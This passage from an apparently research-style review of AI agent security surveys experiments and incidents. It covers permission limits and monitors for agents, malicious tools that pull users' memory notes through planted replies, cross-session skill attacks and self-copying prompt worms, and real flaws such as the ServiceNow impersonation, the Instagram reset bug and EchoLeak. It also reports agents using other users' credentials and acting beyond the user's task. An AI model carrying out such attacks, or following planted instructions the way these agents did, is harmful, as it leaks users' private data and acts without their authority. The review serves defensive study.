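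With scripted agents, the monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions. This is weak evidence of security, because every attack attempts something the rules forbid, so any correct implementation would block it. *DelegateGuard* presents the result as a check that the code matches its specification. A run over 517,401 emails from the energy company Enron is also weak evidence of security. The monitor checks labels and sinks and never reads the text, so the realistic emails test only whether it works at scale.

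The tests with real models are more informative. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases. In a longer test, agents built on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages over several turns and could revise their plans after a refusal. Half of the 90 runs contained an attack. Of those 45 runs, 38 leaked without the monitor and nine leaked with it. All 45 harmless runs finished with the monitor on. These runs used only one small model. A model that followed hidden instructions less often would leak less without the monitor, so the monitor's benefit would look smaller.

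Each of the five workflows had nine attacked runs. Code review leaked in all nine of its runs, and the other four workflows never leaked.

In a version with scripted agents, a simple allowlist of approved sinks also brought the leak rate down to 0.20. The more elaborate grants made a difference in ten further cases, where the monitor stopped actions that the allowlist let through. In these cases, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong kind of data to an approved sink.

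Both methods depend on someone getting the list right. When the researchers added a single external web address to the first grant as a "convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. Those 30 were all the attempts to send data outside and all the attempts to widen authority. The monitor stopped only the 15 attacks that relied on a revoked grant. The opposite mistake, leaving out the permission to transmit, stopped all 45 legitimate actions.

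### When an approved sink is public

Code review leaked because its approved sink is a comment on a repository that outsiders can read. As *DelegateGuard* states in Proposition 1, a monitor that does not inspect content or volume cannot stop a leak through an approved sink that outsiders can see.

The proof starts with a grant that lets an agent post a harmless comment to such a sink. The monitor approves the comment after checking the holder, purpose, labels, operation and sink, and whether the grant is still active. If a secret replaces the comment and everything else stays the same, the monitor must approve the secret too, because its decision depends only on what it checks. An outsider can then read the secret. The monitor also does not check the amount of data, so the secret can be as long as the attacker likes.

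Ana's mail agent is in this position if it is allowed to write to any address. The proposition doesn't cover agents whose approved sinks are all internal. In the experiments, treating every approved sink as internal eliminated the remaining leaks.

The alternative is to inspect the agent's outgoing messages. The researchers tested an output monitor that blocked any message containing a marker they had planted in the secret. In a set of 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's granted authority, it prevented every leak, while the grant-based monitor and the allowlist each let three through. But it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because a contract summary or a customer note is supposed to carry confidential material to the user or a colleague. The test also made detection easier by giving the output monitor an exact string to look for. In practice, it would have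 to recognise a secret that the model had paraphrased.

One compromise is to inspect only text bound for public sinks. In this benchmark, that would have avoided all four wrong refusals, since those messages were going to the user or to internal systems. *DelegateGuard* recommends combining the two kinds of check but leaves that to future work.

### The same request under broad and narrow tokens

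A model may choose different actions on two runs of the same task, so a difference in leaks between two sets of permissions can be partly due to chance. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoided this problem by recording a model's request once and replaying it unchanged under a broad token and under task-scoped ones. The experiment used 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with five small open models and ten attempts at each scenario.

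After reading the planted text, the models made 6,374 valid decisions, and 2,054 of them fell outside the user's task. With the broad token, 1,649 of those 2,054 requests went through, and the rest failed for unrelated reasons. With the task-scoped tokens, none of them went through, and the service did not refuse any legitimate requests.

Hagverdiyev points out that a correctly enforced limit should produce a result of zero. The permissions for each scenario were also correct from the start, because the researcher set them and software didn't have to guess them. The experiment's contribution is to separate two events that a single leak rate would combine. About a third of the decisions were compromised whichever token the agent held, and the token determined only whether the service carried them out.

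One of the narrow conditions also tied the token to a private key. Unsurprisingly, this made no difference to the count, since such keys protect against stolen tokens and in this test the agent itself made the bad request. In an earlier pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. None of these limits can prevent that, because a list of permitted actions and resources cannot restrict an action to a single use.

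### One limit per task or one per agent

When several agents share a task, permissions that fit the whole task can be too broad for each agent. Suppose a developer asks for a fix to some failing tests, and one agent runs the tests while another edits the source code. The test output contains a plausible request, planted by an attacker, to change a security key in the source code. The task requires editing source code, so a task-wide limit permits the change, even though the agent that read the request has no reason to edit anything.

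Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built a system called CapScope to close this gap. Before any agent opens a file, a language model predicts which permissions the task will need from the user's request and the project's file names. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as an upper limit. Each agent then receives only some of the permissions within that limit. They compared CapScope with three looser arrangements, with 75 attacked runs of each.

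| Limit on the agents | Runs in which the attacker's action took effect | Repairs completed | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of familiar dangers | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One limit for the whole task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, with separate limits for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list hardly helped because the attacker asked for ordinary edits and commands, which such lists allow. A limit for the whole task stopped less than a third of the attacks that otherwise succeeded. Separate limits stopped all but three, which came through a file of project instructions that agents load automatically. Even with separate limits, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs.

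These permissions were predicted by software, unlike those in Hagverdiyev's scenarios, which makes the result more useful. In two of CapScope's seven failed repairs, the predicted ceiling left out a permission the repair needed. The agents also repeated requests after a refusal, which partly explains why the average run took more than twice as long. The test covered five small Python repairs with one model, and it counted unwanted edits and commands, not leaks. Bouras and colleagues say that CapScope does not protect confidentiality, since an agent can still use search commands to read files outside its limit.

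### Checking the tool but not the call

All these limits need a checkpoint between the model's proposal and its execution. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, looked for one in the public source code of three sets of software: the agent-building tools LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and a toolkit that connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks the values in a call against a policy before executing it. For example, they can check that an account number has the right form, but not whether the agent may pay that account.

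Mellafe Zuvic fixed a model's output so that it proposed changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's standard code carried out the change on a mock payment system. A checker called ScopeGate refused the identical call because the new account was not on the operator's approved list. ScopeGate also refused 48 hand-written attempts to get round it and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. It allowed ten legitimate calls. Testing exposed a flaw in an early version, which accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because that value is never greater than the ceiling.

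The audit concerns default behavior, and a developer can add such a check to any of these frameworks. Stripe's own servers, which the audit did not cover, may have one. The list of approved values must come from a source the model cannot influence, because the text that corrupts the call could otherwise corrupt the list too.

Such a checkpoint prevents more when the model attempts unauthorised actions more often. In a companion test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. A firm that runs its agents on cheaper models therefore relies more on the permissions that limit them.

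OAuth scopes have a similar gap. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a scope that permits "transfer" when the user meant "transfer $100 to Bob". Their system, PAuth, works out the permitted operations, including amounts and recipients, from the wording of the task. They tested it with 100 legitimate tasks and 634 hostile calls. According to Hagverdiyev, PAuth responded to all 634 hostile calls by asking for the user's approval rather than refusing them outright. It authorised 71 of the 100 legitimate tasks without interrupting the user, and all 100 after someone reworded them more precisely.

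### Finding the fewest permissions

Writing a precise policy for every task would take more work than most users or companies will do. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. It lists the methods each scope allows, such as reading or deleting a message, and ranks one scope above another if it allows everything the other does and more. Scope names are not a reliable guide to this ranking. Outlook's "Mail.Read", for example, is not a smaller version of "Mail.ReadWrite", although the names suggest it is.

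The agent submits a plan that lists its intended tool calls. A solver then picks the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all, where the cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. If *x*ᵥ is 1 when the solver picks scope *v* and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is to

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, provided that every planned call has at least one chosen scope that allows it

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately does not always give the best combination. Suppose one call works under scope P, which allows five methods, or scope Q, which allows eight, while a second call works only under Q. Choosing separately selects both P and Q, whose method counts add up to 13, but Q alone covers both calls with eight. Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 methods can be authorised in more than one way.

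If the plan needs new permissions, the user can approve them for one use, for the session, or permanently. A checker then compares each call with the approved permissions and attaches the user's real credentials, so the agent never holds them. Suppose Ana's agent has permission only to read her mail, and a hidden instruction causes it to add a deletion to its plan. Ana sees a request for wider access and can refuse it. But if she has already approved sending, an instruction to send a message to the wrong person triggers no request. The system also still stores the real credentials, so a thief who copied them would bypass the checker.

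On invented requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, the system added 1–6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the permissions. Commercial models from 2025 chose the minimum permissions in 70–83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20–34%. This added about six cents to the cost of a complex request. These figures do not measure how many attacks failed.

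Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on the connectors ChatGPT and Claude use to reach outside services, and found six that requested more access than their advertised functions required. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised only for reading mail. Access to 32 methods would have been enough, but it requested 50, including ones that modify and delete messages.

MiniScope works from the agent's plan, which hostile text can change midway through a task. Setting permissions from the task description before the agent reads anything avoids this, but requires predicting what the agent will need. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured this trade-off in an invented company with 15 permissions, weighted by risk. Compared with giving an agent all 15, limiting it to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the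 weighted total. Adding a small model that predicted each task's needs raised the reduction to 84.4%. But 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% includes those wrongly removed permissions.

### When people set the limit

MiniScope and PAuth both ask the user when the software lacks clear authority, and Zhu and colleagues assume that users then make sound decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested how well people make such decisions. They asked 203 adults in the United States to imagine training a future assistant and to decide which data it could share with which tools. A quarter of the questions included requests for data that the task did not need.

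No participant got every decision right, and only 18.7% chose correctly for at least 90% of the data types they saw. Over-sharing was more common than withholding data a task needed. Only 3.0% of participants never over-shared, while 8.9% never withheld anything a task needed. Sensitive data was the exception, with participants withholding a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0% of the time, even though some tasks required them.

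The participants also tended to defer to the agent. When it asked for data it didn't need, participants who had thought the data necessary shared it 78.2% of the time. Even those who had correctly judged it unnecessary agreed to share it in more than a third of cases.

Wu and colleagues then tried to predict the participants' choices, so that software could make most of the decisions. Their predictor combined each person's past answers with those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, or 66.9% without past answers from that person. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on the requests where the predictor was most confident, but these were only 25.9% of the total. Accuracy for payment details was 59.1%. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the study's data, emphasises how much choices vary between people, and that the same person may share a location with one app but not another.

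People share more than a task needs, so a perfect predictor of their choices would over-share too.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether standing rules, which a person can set calmly in advance, make better use of people's judgment. The study had 113 participants with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group was asked to approve each action individually, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

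The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Its participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. They often agreed when the agent asked, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The experiment involved no attacker, but an attacker whose request reaches the user as an ordinary approval prompt could benefit from this habit of agreeing.

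### From leaks per workflow to records per firm

None of these experiments measures how many records an attacker would collect from many users. *DelegateGuard* counts the workflows that leaked, so a run that leaks one clause counts the same as a run that leaks a whole mailbox. The researchers also planted an instruction in every attacked run. The 0.20 is therefore the chance of a leak once an attack has reached the agent, whereas *p* in the exposure formula also depends on how many users the attacker can reach.

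All the leaks came from one workflow, so a leak rate of 0.20 per workflow does not mean that every user has a one-in-five chance of being a victim. Suppose that a fifth of the imaginary firm's staff use a code-review agent with a public sink, that an attacker reaches everyone, and that each leak exposes everything the user can read. If those 200 people make up ten complete teams, the attacker gets 230,000 records. If the 200 victims are instead spread randomly across the firm, the leak rate per workflow is the same, but the attacker gets about 309,000 records because nearly every team's shared records leak.

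The experiments also isolated each run from the others. Hagverdiyev reset the service before every replay, and Bouras and colleagues gave each run its own copy of the project. This makes the comparison between permissions fair, but it means an instruction left in a shared memory or tool during one run could not reach the next.

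## Experiments on attacks that reach other sessions and other users

Deployed agents often keep memories, files and installed tools between sessions, and some serve several users. Recent experiments keep these in place between sessions to test whether an attacker who gets into one session gains anything in later sessions or from other users.

### Separate memories, one shared tool

Many assistants have a long-term memory, a database of notes from earlier conversations. When a request arrives, the program finds the notes closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's context. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory supplier Mem0 protect these notes by tying each one to a user's account. Mem0 keeps everyone's notes in one physical database, but a search under Ana's identifier never returns Ben's, so a malicious user can retrieve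 only their own notes, whatever they ask.

User scoping does not stop a malicious tool from collecting Ana's notes, because the notes already belong to *A*(Ana). Agents routinely put remembered facts into tool calls, such as a health condition in a request for a medical appointment. Ana's own agent searches her notes under her identifier, so the search passes the isolation check, and the agent then sends the result to the outside company that runs the tool.

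The agent also uses the tool's replies as search text, so the tool's developer can influence which notes it retrieves. In earlier attacks, a malicious user put an instruction and a search topic into one query. When Gao and colleagues put both into a tool's reply, the instruction distorted the search and the agent kept retrieving the same notes. They therefore put the instruction to pass on whatever the agent retrieves in the tool's first reply, where it remains in the conversation's short-term memory. Later replies contain only topics, chosen to lead to notes the attacker doesn't yet have.

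Agent frameworks typically allow 5 to 20 tool calls per request. Before the limit stops the extraction, the tool plants a second instruction to restart it later. If the instruction stays in short-term memory, an unrelated question in the same conversation can trigger it. If the agent saves the instruction to long-term memory, Ana can trigger it in a new conversation by asking something that resembles the harmless text around it.

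Each test had one victim with 200 notes. These are the results for an agent built on GPT-5-mini:

| How the victim uses the agent | Medical notes extracted | Personal notes extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 requests that call the tool | 80.0% | 57.5% |
| 20 requests that call the tool, each followed by other questions in the same conversation | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| One such request, followed by other questions in the same conversation | 14.0% | 5.0% |
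| One such request, then 200 ordinary questions in new conversations | 76.5% | 69.0% |

The first row is the paper's "unlimited" case, in which the best earlier method, adapted to work through a tool, extracted 30.0% of the medical notes. The last row is the most worrying for harvesting because the victim calls the tool only once. The 200 questions in that test were related to the planted text, which helped the attacker, but the tool still obtained 42.0% with less closely related questions.

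The attack was not well hidden, because the agent properly answered only 61.5% of the user's requests in the first medical test. A real user might have given up on the tool well before the two-hundredth request. Gao and colleagues also tried the attack on isolated copies of two production platforms, Dify and Coze, filled with records from a public dataset, and extraction rates ranged from 29.5% to 67.5%. In the first medical test, a warning in the agent's instructions cut the rate from 80.0% to 32.5%, while using a second model to screen the tool's replies instead cut it to 54.0%. They recommend isolating memory by tool as well as by user, so that a weather service could not receive medical notes.

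### How much of the multi-user claim anyone measured

Gao and colleagues describe two ways to exploit many users through one tool. In bulk collection, the developer takes whatever is available from everyone whose agent calls the tool. In targeted profiling, the developer also makes users log in through OAuth. The agent then presents an access token that can contain claims about the user, such as an account identifier, and the developer uses them to link each stolen note to a person. Services normally use these claims to check permissions, but here the developer can use them to identify whom to blackmail.

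The paper lists identity-linked extraction among the things it demonstrates, but its discussion of multiple users reports no experiment and gives neither a number of users nor a success rate. Linking notes to a user's identity is still plausible, because a tool server has to check the tokens it receives and may learn the user's account in doing so. Even with only a pseudonym, the developer could group one person's notes together, and the notes might reveal that person's name.

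The measured share of notes stolen is for one person, and the exposure formula gives a rough idea of what it could mean for many. Each note in an isolated memory has only one reader, so victims' notes don't overlap and every new victim adds a full share. If 50 of the imaginary firm's 1,000 staff each had 200 notes and called the tool 20 times, a rate of 47% would give the attacker 4,700 notes. The 50 is an assumption, because no experiment measured how many staff would be victims. The victims would not be independent either, because a developer could turn a working tool malicious after people had installed it, by changing its behaviour on the developer's own server, and that one decision would expose all of them.

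The developer might not have to tailor the tool to each user's model, either. *ContextLeak* (2026) describes malicious tools that extract users' prompts and conversation histories. Tools developed against an agent running one small model, Qwen-3-8B, also worked on agents running other models.

### One memory for everybody

If several users share one memory, the agent can cross the boundary between them with no attacker present. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users whose accounts an agent can log into and change. They distinguish three events:

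- Exposure: another user's credential reaches the model's context.
- Behaviour: the agent makes a call in that user's account.
- Harm: something in that account changes.

In their setting the probability of harm is then a product:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(behaviour, given exposure) × P(harm, given behaviour)

Agents seldom used the other users' credentials they saw, so a test that counts only exposures overstates how often they act in the wrong account. When one store held 763 past logins from all the users, a search returned another user's credential for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. Other ways of writing and searching the notes gave rates from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only splitting the store by user removed the exposure. DeepSeek Flash acted in the wrong account in none of 60 runs when the notes described past episodes, and in three of 60 when they were worded as facts about the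 current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs.

So and colleagues then built a stress test in which they replaced the user's own credential for one app with another user's valid credential, under a heading that made it look like the user's own record. Seven models each used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs (80–94%) and changed something in it in 4 to 15 runs (at most 43%). When the user's own credential was also present, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek Flash and from 31 to none for Sonnet.

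The stress test does not estimate how often this happens in practice, and So and colleagues don't claim it does. Using the login under that heading was arguably just following instructions. But the conditions are not absurd, because for 79.5% of required apps, every note the search returned belonged to somebody else. When the researchers reworded naturally retrieved notes as the user's own records and showed DeepSeek Flash only the top one, misuse rose to between 34 and 36 of 60 runs.

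For data theft, the behaviour figure is the more useful of the two, because the audit does not count reading someone's mail as harm when nothing in the account changes. Most of the misuse in the mail app was only reading. The benchmark's ordinary success checks also missed some of the misuse. In one run, the agent bought earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine tests.

Naming the owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to one. When the note wrongly named the current user as the owner, misuse rose again, to as many as 32 of 35 runs, so the login system has to supply the name instead of the model guessing it.

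Unlike the malicious tool, a pooled memory does take a session of *u* outside *A*(*u*). The mail server receives Ben's valid login and applies Ben's permissions, and it cannot detect that the agent is working for Ana. The remedy is fairly conventional. In MemLeak, another experiment covered in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), dividing the store, filtering it by owner, and checking the owner of each result could each block this kind of disclosure between simulated users.

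Those fixes help less when several people talk to one agent in the same context. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) found that privacy violations increased over successive interactions, although its scenarios were synthetic and its users simulated. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a leak rate of roughly 40% for summaries of multi-party meetings, even when the agent had explicit privacy instructions.

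### Files that carry an attack into the next session

The files an agent writes remain after the conversation is wiped. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition*, Liao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that pass from one session to the next through such files. Their attacker supplies two skills, which are packages of instructions, code and other resources that an agent loads for a particular kind of job.

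In one example, the user asks the agent to import records from a public folder into a database. The first skill's script searches the folder above the public one, so it also imports private records. In a later session, the user asks the agent, which has no memory of the first session, for a package of data for a contractor. The second skill contains an instruction to include everything in the database.

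The agent gains no new permission at any point. It could already read both folders and was supposed to send the package. What it lacked was the user's authority to put the private records to this use. Attacks of this type succeeded in 59.5% of runs, and in 40.0% the damage came about through the intended handover between sessions. (In the others, the violation occurred without completing that chain, for instance because the agent did the damage in the first session.)

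This is a problem for task scoping because the task in the second session needs the database, so a limit drawn around that task lets the private records through. Records would get past the imaginary firm's 2% limit in the same way if one session's output carried them into the next. A label on the data, like those in *DelegateGuard*, would help only if it stayed attached when a script copied the records.

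Liao and colleagues also tested planted instructions and false facts. Across 1,890 runs with seven models, 64.7% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 46.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 77.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. In 53.0% of all runs, the agent both finished the user's work and achieved the attacker's aim, so a user's satisfaction with the work is poor evidence that nothing went wrong. The best defence they tried told the agent where each file had come from and had a second model review its actions. In three agent set-ups, this defence reduced the attack success rate from 69.5% to 10.9%, and the agents completed more of their legitimate tasks.

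The attacker in these tests controlled both skills, the sessions shared one workspace, and nobody had to approve the agent's calls. So the attack crossed sessions but not users. A popular skill could reach many people, though. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared conversation context, memory and reusable skills as places to plant an attack for later, and found skills the most vulnerable overall. It also found that models that mostly resisted an attack within a single request could still be compromised when the attack was spread over several.

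### Prompts that copy themselves

An attacker can also use one victim's agent to reach the next victim. In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built an "AI worm" called Morris II to test this with email assistants. The assistants stored incoming mail and searched it when drafting replies. The attack email instructed the assistant to repeat the email's text in its output, so a reply could include that text along with private details from the victim's mailbox.

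A test of a worm that spreads between AI assistants by email used 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about one in five messages generated under one configuration compromised a new assistant. Over 20 hops between assistants, the success rate stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now old, and the work showed that such a worm was feasible but did not show that one was spreading on public email.

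*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that loads its standing instructions from files it can also edit. A message in a shared channel causes the agent to add the attacker's text to one of these files. The agent then loads that text at the start of every session and passes it on to other agents. The whole cycle worked in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. Some chains from agent to agent reached five hops, the most the test allowed.

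Blocking shell commands stopped the attacker's commands from running, but the agents kept spreading the text. Running all the agent's tools in an isolated container stopped the spread, because changes made there never reached the real instruction file. None of the 82 public configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read had this isolation turned on.

Zhang and colleagues also projected from the laboratory rates that the worm could infect about 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that in each cycle every agent meets five others and owners clean up only 5% of infections. They expect slower spread in reality, where other messages compete for the agent's attention, people may notice odd requests, and some owners change the default settings.

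Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, carried a similar attack across three agent frameworks, using only permissions the agents already had. On one framework, they tested whether removing permissions would help. An infected agent without messaging stayed infected but could not spread the attack text, while one without file writing could spread the text but not keep it. Removing both permissions stopped the attack but also prevented the agent from doing its normal work. Their evidence is weaker than Zhang and colleagues' because they mostly report whether an attack worked, not how often, and the models they name are GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

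### From one private assistant to another

All these worms need agents that read one another's messages or process incoming mail automatically. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates people who each have an assistant that does neither. Each assistant has a private memory and workspace, and only reads and writes documents that the users pass around.

An infected document contains instructions for the assistant to remember a goal set by the attacker, and to send any document it later writes through an outside service before saving it. The attacker runs that service, which adds a copy of the instructions to the document. When a colleague asks their own assistant to read the document, the cycle repeats. The experiments covered 36 workflows of 3 to 12 people, each starting with one infected document, and three workflows of 30 people, each starting with three infected documents.

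| Model behind every assistant | Assistants infected, small workflows (average) | Assistants infected, 30-person workflows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% |

An assistant counted as "infected" if its memory contained the attacker's aim. Of the infected assistants, 96–100% also sent files to the attacker. This high rate is not very surprising, because the infection spreads by sending files out. The attacker receives the documents that infected assistants write, which may be far less than everything their users can read. The attacker still collects documents from many users, even though their memories and permissions remained separate throughout.

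In the larger workflows, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody else, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. The three biggest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. In the theory of total exposure, a widely shared document is more likely to leak because it has many readers, and here it also creates more victims. Clearing one assistant's memory doesn't end the outbreak, since the next infected document can bring the infection back. In one run, a single document kept infecting new readers over 41 time steps.

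Better models made the attack harder to develop. The search for instructions that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 test jobs. The researchers stopped the search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then, the infection was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. They warn that this does not show Grok is immune, since Luna had looked similarly resistant at a comparable stage. An attacker needs to do the search only once per model, because the finished instructions worked with aims and workflows they had not been tuned for. A list of approved outside addresses would block the route through the attacker's service, but OpenClaw, which the tests used, has no such list by default.

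*Share-Borne AI Virus* also cites a September 2026 report from OpenAI that self-copying injections emerged during adversarial training of its models. The injections copied themselves into email, files and chains of Slack messages. OpenAI observed no effect outside simulated tool calls.

### What a planted attack leaves out

Like the *DelegateGuard* tests, most of these experiments start after the attack has arrived, so their rates are not values of *p*. In the memory tests, the victim has already installed the malicious tool. In the skill tests, the user has already installed both bad skills, and *AgentWorm* gives the attacker up to three attempts at persuasion.

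Only two of the studies measured both how often an attack or stray credential reached an agent and how often the agent then acted on it. In the study of shared memory, exposure was common and misuse was rare. The pattern was closer to the reverse with infected documents. Depending on the model, an uninfected assistant encountered an infected document in 18–55% of its reads and adopted the attacker's aim in 69–100% of those encounters. It would therefore be a mistake to infer one rate from the other, or to multiply rates from different experiments.

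Some attacks look easier than they would be in practice because the simulated users don't remove a tool that keeps failing, question strange instructions in a report, or call a colleague. The simulated populations are also unusually uniform. Every assistant in a *Share-Borne AI Virus* workflow ran the same model, and the attacker had prepared for that model. The infection might stall in a firm that uses a mixture of models, but nobody tested this. However, a real attacker can choose the most popular tool, try for months and ignore the failures, whereas the researchers froze their attack before the final test.

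*SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, found limited controlled evidence on two other attack routes: leaks between parties through timing or network traffic, and one party stealing another's tool prompts.

These experiments don't measure total exposure either. Gao and colleagues count distinct notes, but from one victim at a time. The worm experiments count infected agents, but 20 infected assistants might give the attacker 20 unrelated files or 20 drafts of the same one.

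## Flaws found in agents already in use

Unlike agents in laboratory tests, which have only the protections a researcher gives them, commercial agents come with their vendors' filters, login systems and approval prompts. Since 2025, researchers and criminals have found ways past several of these protections. In some cases the agent acted for the wrong person, or with authority that the person asking lacked. In others it acted for its real user and within that user's permissions, but still leaked data.

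| Flaw | Whose authority the agent used | Who gave the instruction | Where the data or access went | User scoping in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow impersonation | An employee's | An outsider who knew the employee's email address | A new administrator account | Yes |
| Instagram account recovery | The support tool's own | Anyone in the support chat | An email address of the requester's choice | No |
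| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | An employee's | The sender of an email | A server under the sender's control | Yes |
| ForcedLeak, in Salesforce Agentforce | An employee's | Anyone who filled in a public web form | A lapsed web domain, open to any buyer | Yes |
| ServiceNow ticket | An administrator's | An employee with few rights | That employee's own ticket | Yes |

### An email address as proof of identity

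ServiceNow sells software that large companies use for support tickets and staff requests. Its chatbot also takes messages from outside programs such as Slack, so an employee can order a laptop without logging in to ServiceNow. The outside program presents a secret to show that it is approved, and ServiceNow then links the sender to an employee's account.

Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security for business software, reported in October 2025 that both steps were unsafe in connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The secret was the same for every customer, and the linking step required an email address but no password or second factor. An outsider who had the secret and knew an employee's email address could talk to the chatbot as that employee.

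At first this was of little use to an attacker, because the replies went to an address the attacker did not control. But Costello found an internal script that could start any active AI agent the impersonated user had permission to run, including agents the company had never made available in a chat. One agent, which ServiceNow supplied to all its customers, could create records in any table. Posing as an administrator, Costello used it to create an account with administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before acting, but an attacker posing as the administrator could simply approve the request.

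User scoping did not fail here. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes an outsider who can do whatever the impersonated user is entitled to do. Under the intersection rule *E* = *U* ∩ *A*, the attacker was still limited to *U* but could choose which user's access *U* represented. Such an attacker does not need to collect from many employees, since one administrator may be able to read nearly everything. The calculations for the imaginary firm left out this danger because they gave all 1,000 people equally large access sets.

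A smaller *A* would have reduced the harm. ServiceNow changed the secret, removed the record-creating agent, and fixed the flaw within a week of the report. AppOmni advises companies to switch off unused agents and to require a second factor when linking accounts. The second factor would have prevented the impersonation itself.

### Password resets for whoever asked

A flaw in Instagram's account recovery harmed users. Meta, which owns Instagram, ran an AI support assistant that could send password-reset links to people locked out of their accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, a separate piece of code should have checked that the requester's email address matched the one on the account, but it did not. Anyone could therefore request a link for someone else's account, set a new password, and log in unless the owner had turned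 on two-factor authentication.

The support tool was a confused deputy, and the flaw also let attackers harvest accounts, because the same missing check gave them one after another. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports that the breach began on 17 April 2026, was discovered on 31 May, and affected 20,225 people. This total is probably a maximum. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users there an upper bound, because some of the logins may have been by the real owners.

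*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents that put the number of affected accounts at roughly 34,000. Attackers breached 20,000 of these and changed the user names of more than 3,500. Two-factor authentication may explain why many of the others were not breached. Jane Wong, a security researcher whose account was taken over, told Reuters that she got it back in 5 to 10 minutes.

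The attackers could read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, though Meta does not know what they read. A direct message involves at least two people, so the breach also exposed people whose own accounts stayed safe.

People disagree about whether the AI was at fault. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* quotes Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift, who said the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Meta said in its breach notice that the tool "worked properly", as quoted by Whittaker (2026) in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. Both can be right. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the attackers say they simply asked, so they did not need a hidden instruction. A more suspicious model might have refused some of them, but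 ordinary code should handle comparing two email addresses. Mellafe Zuvic found the same gap in the default settings of agent-building tools.

User scoping would have prevented these thefts, but only by making the service useless. Someone locked out of an account cannot log in, so *U* is empty, and so is its intersection with any other set. Losing the service would matter, since Meta says its automated support agents raised the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% last year. A better rule is to send reset links only to the address already on the account. Each malicious request would then only have sent the owner an unexpected email.

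### One email to Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the mail, files and chats they can access and passing the results to a language model. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 that an outsider could make Copilot leak those results by sending an employee one email.

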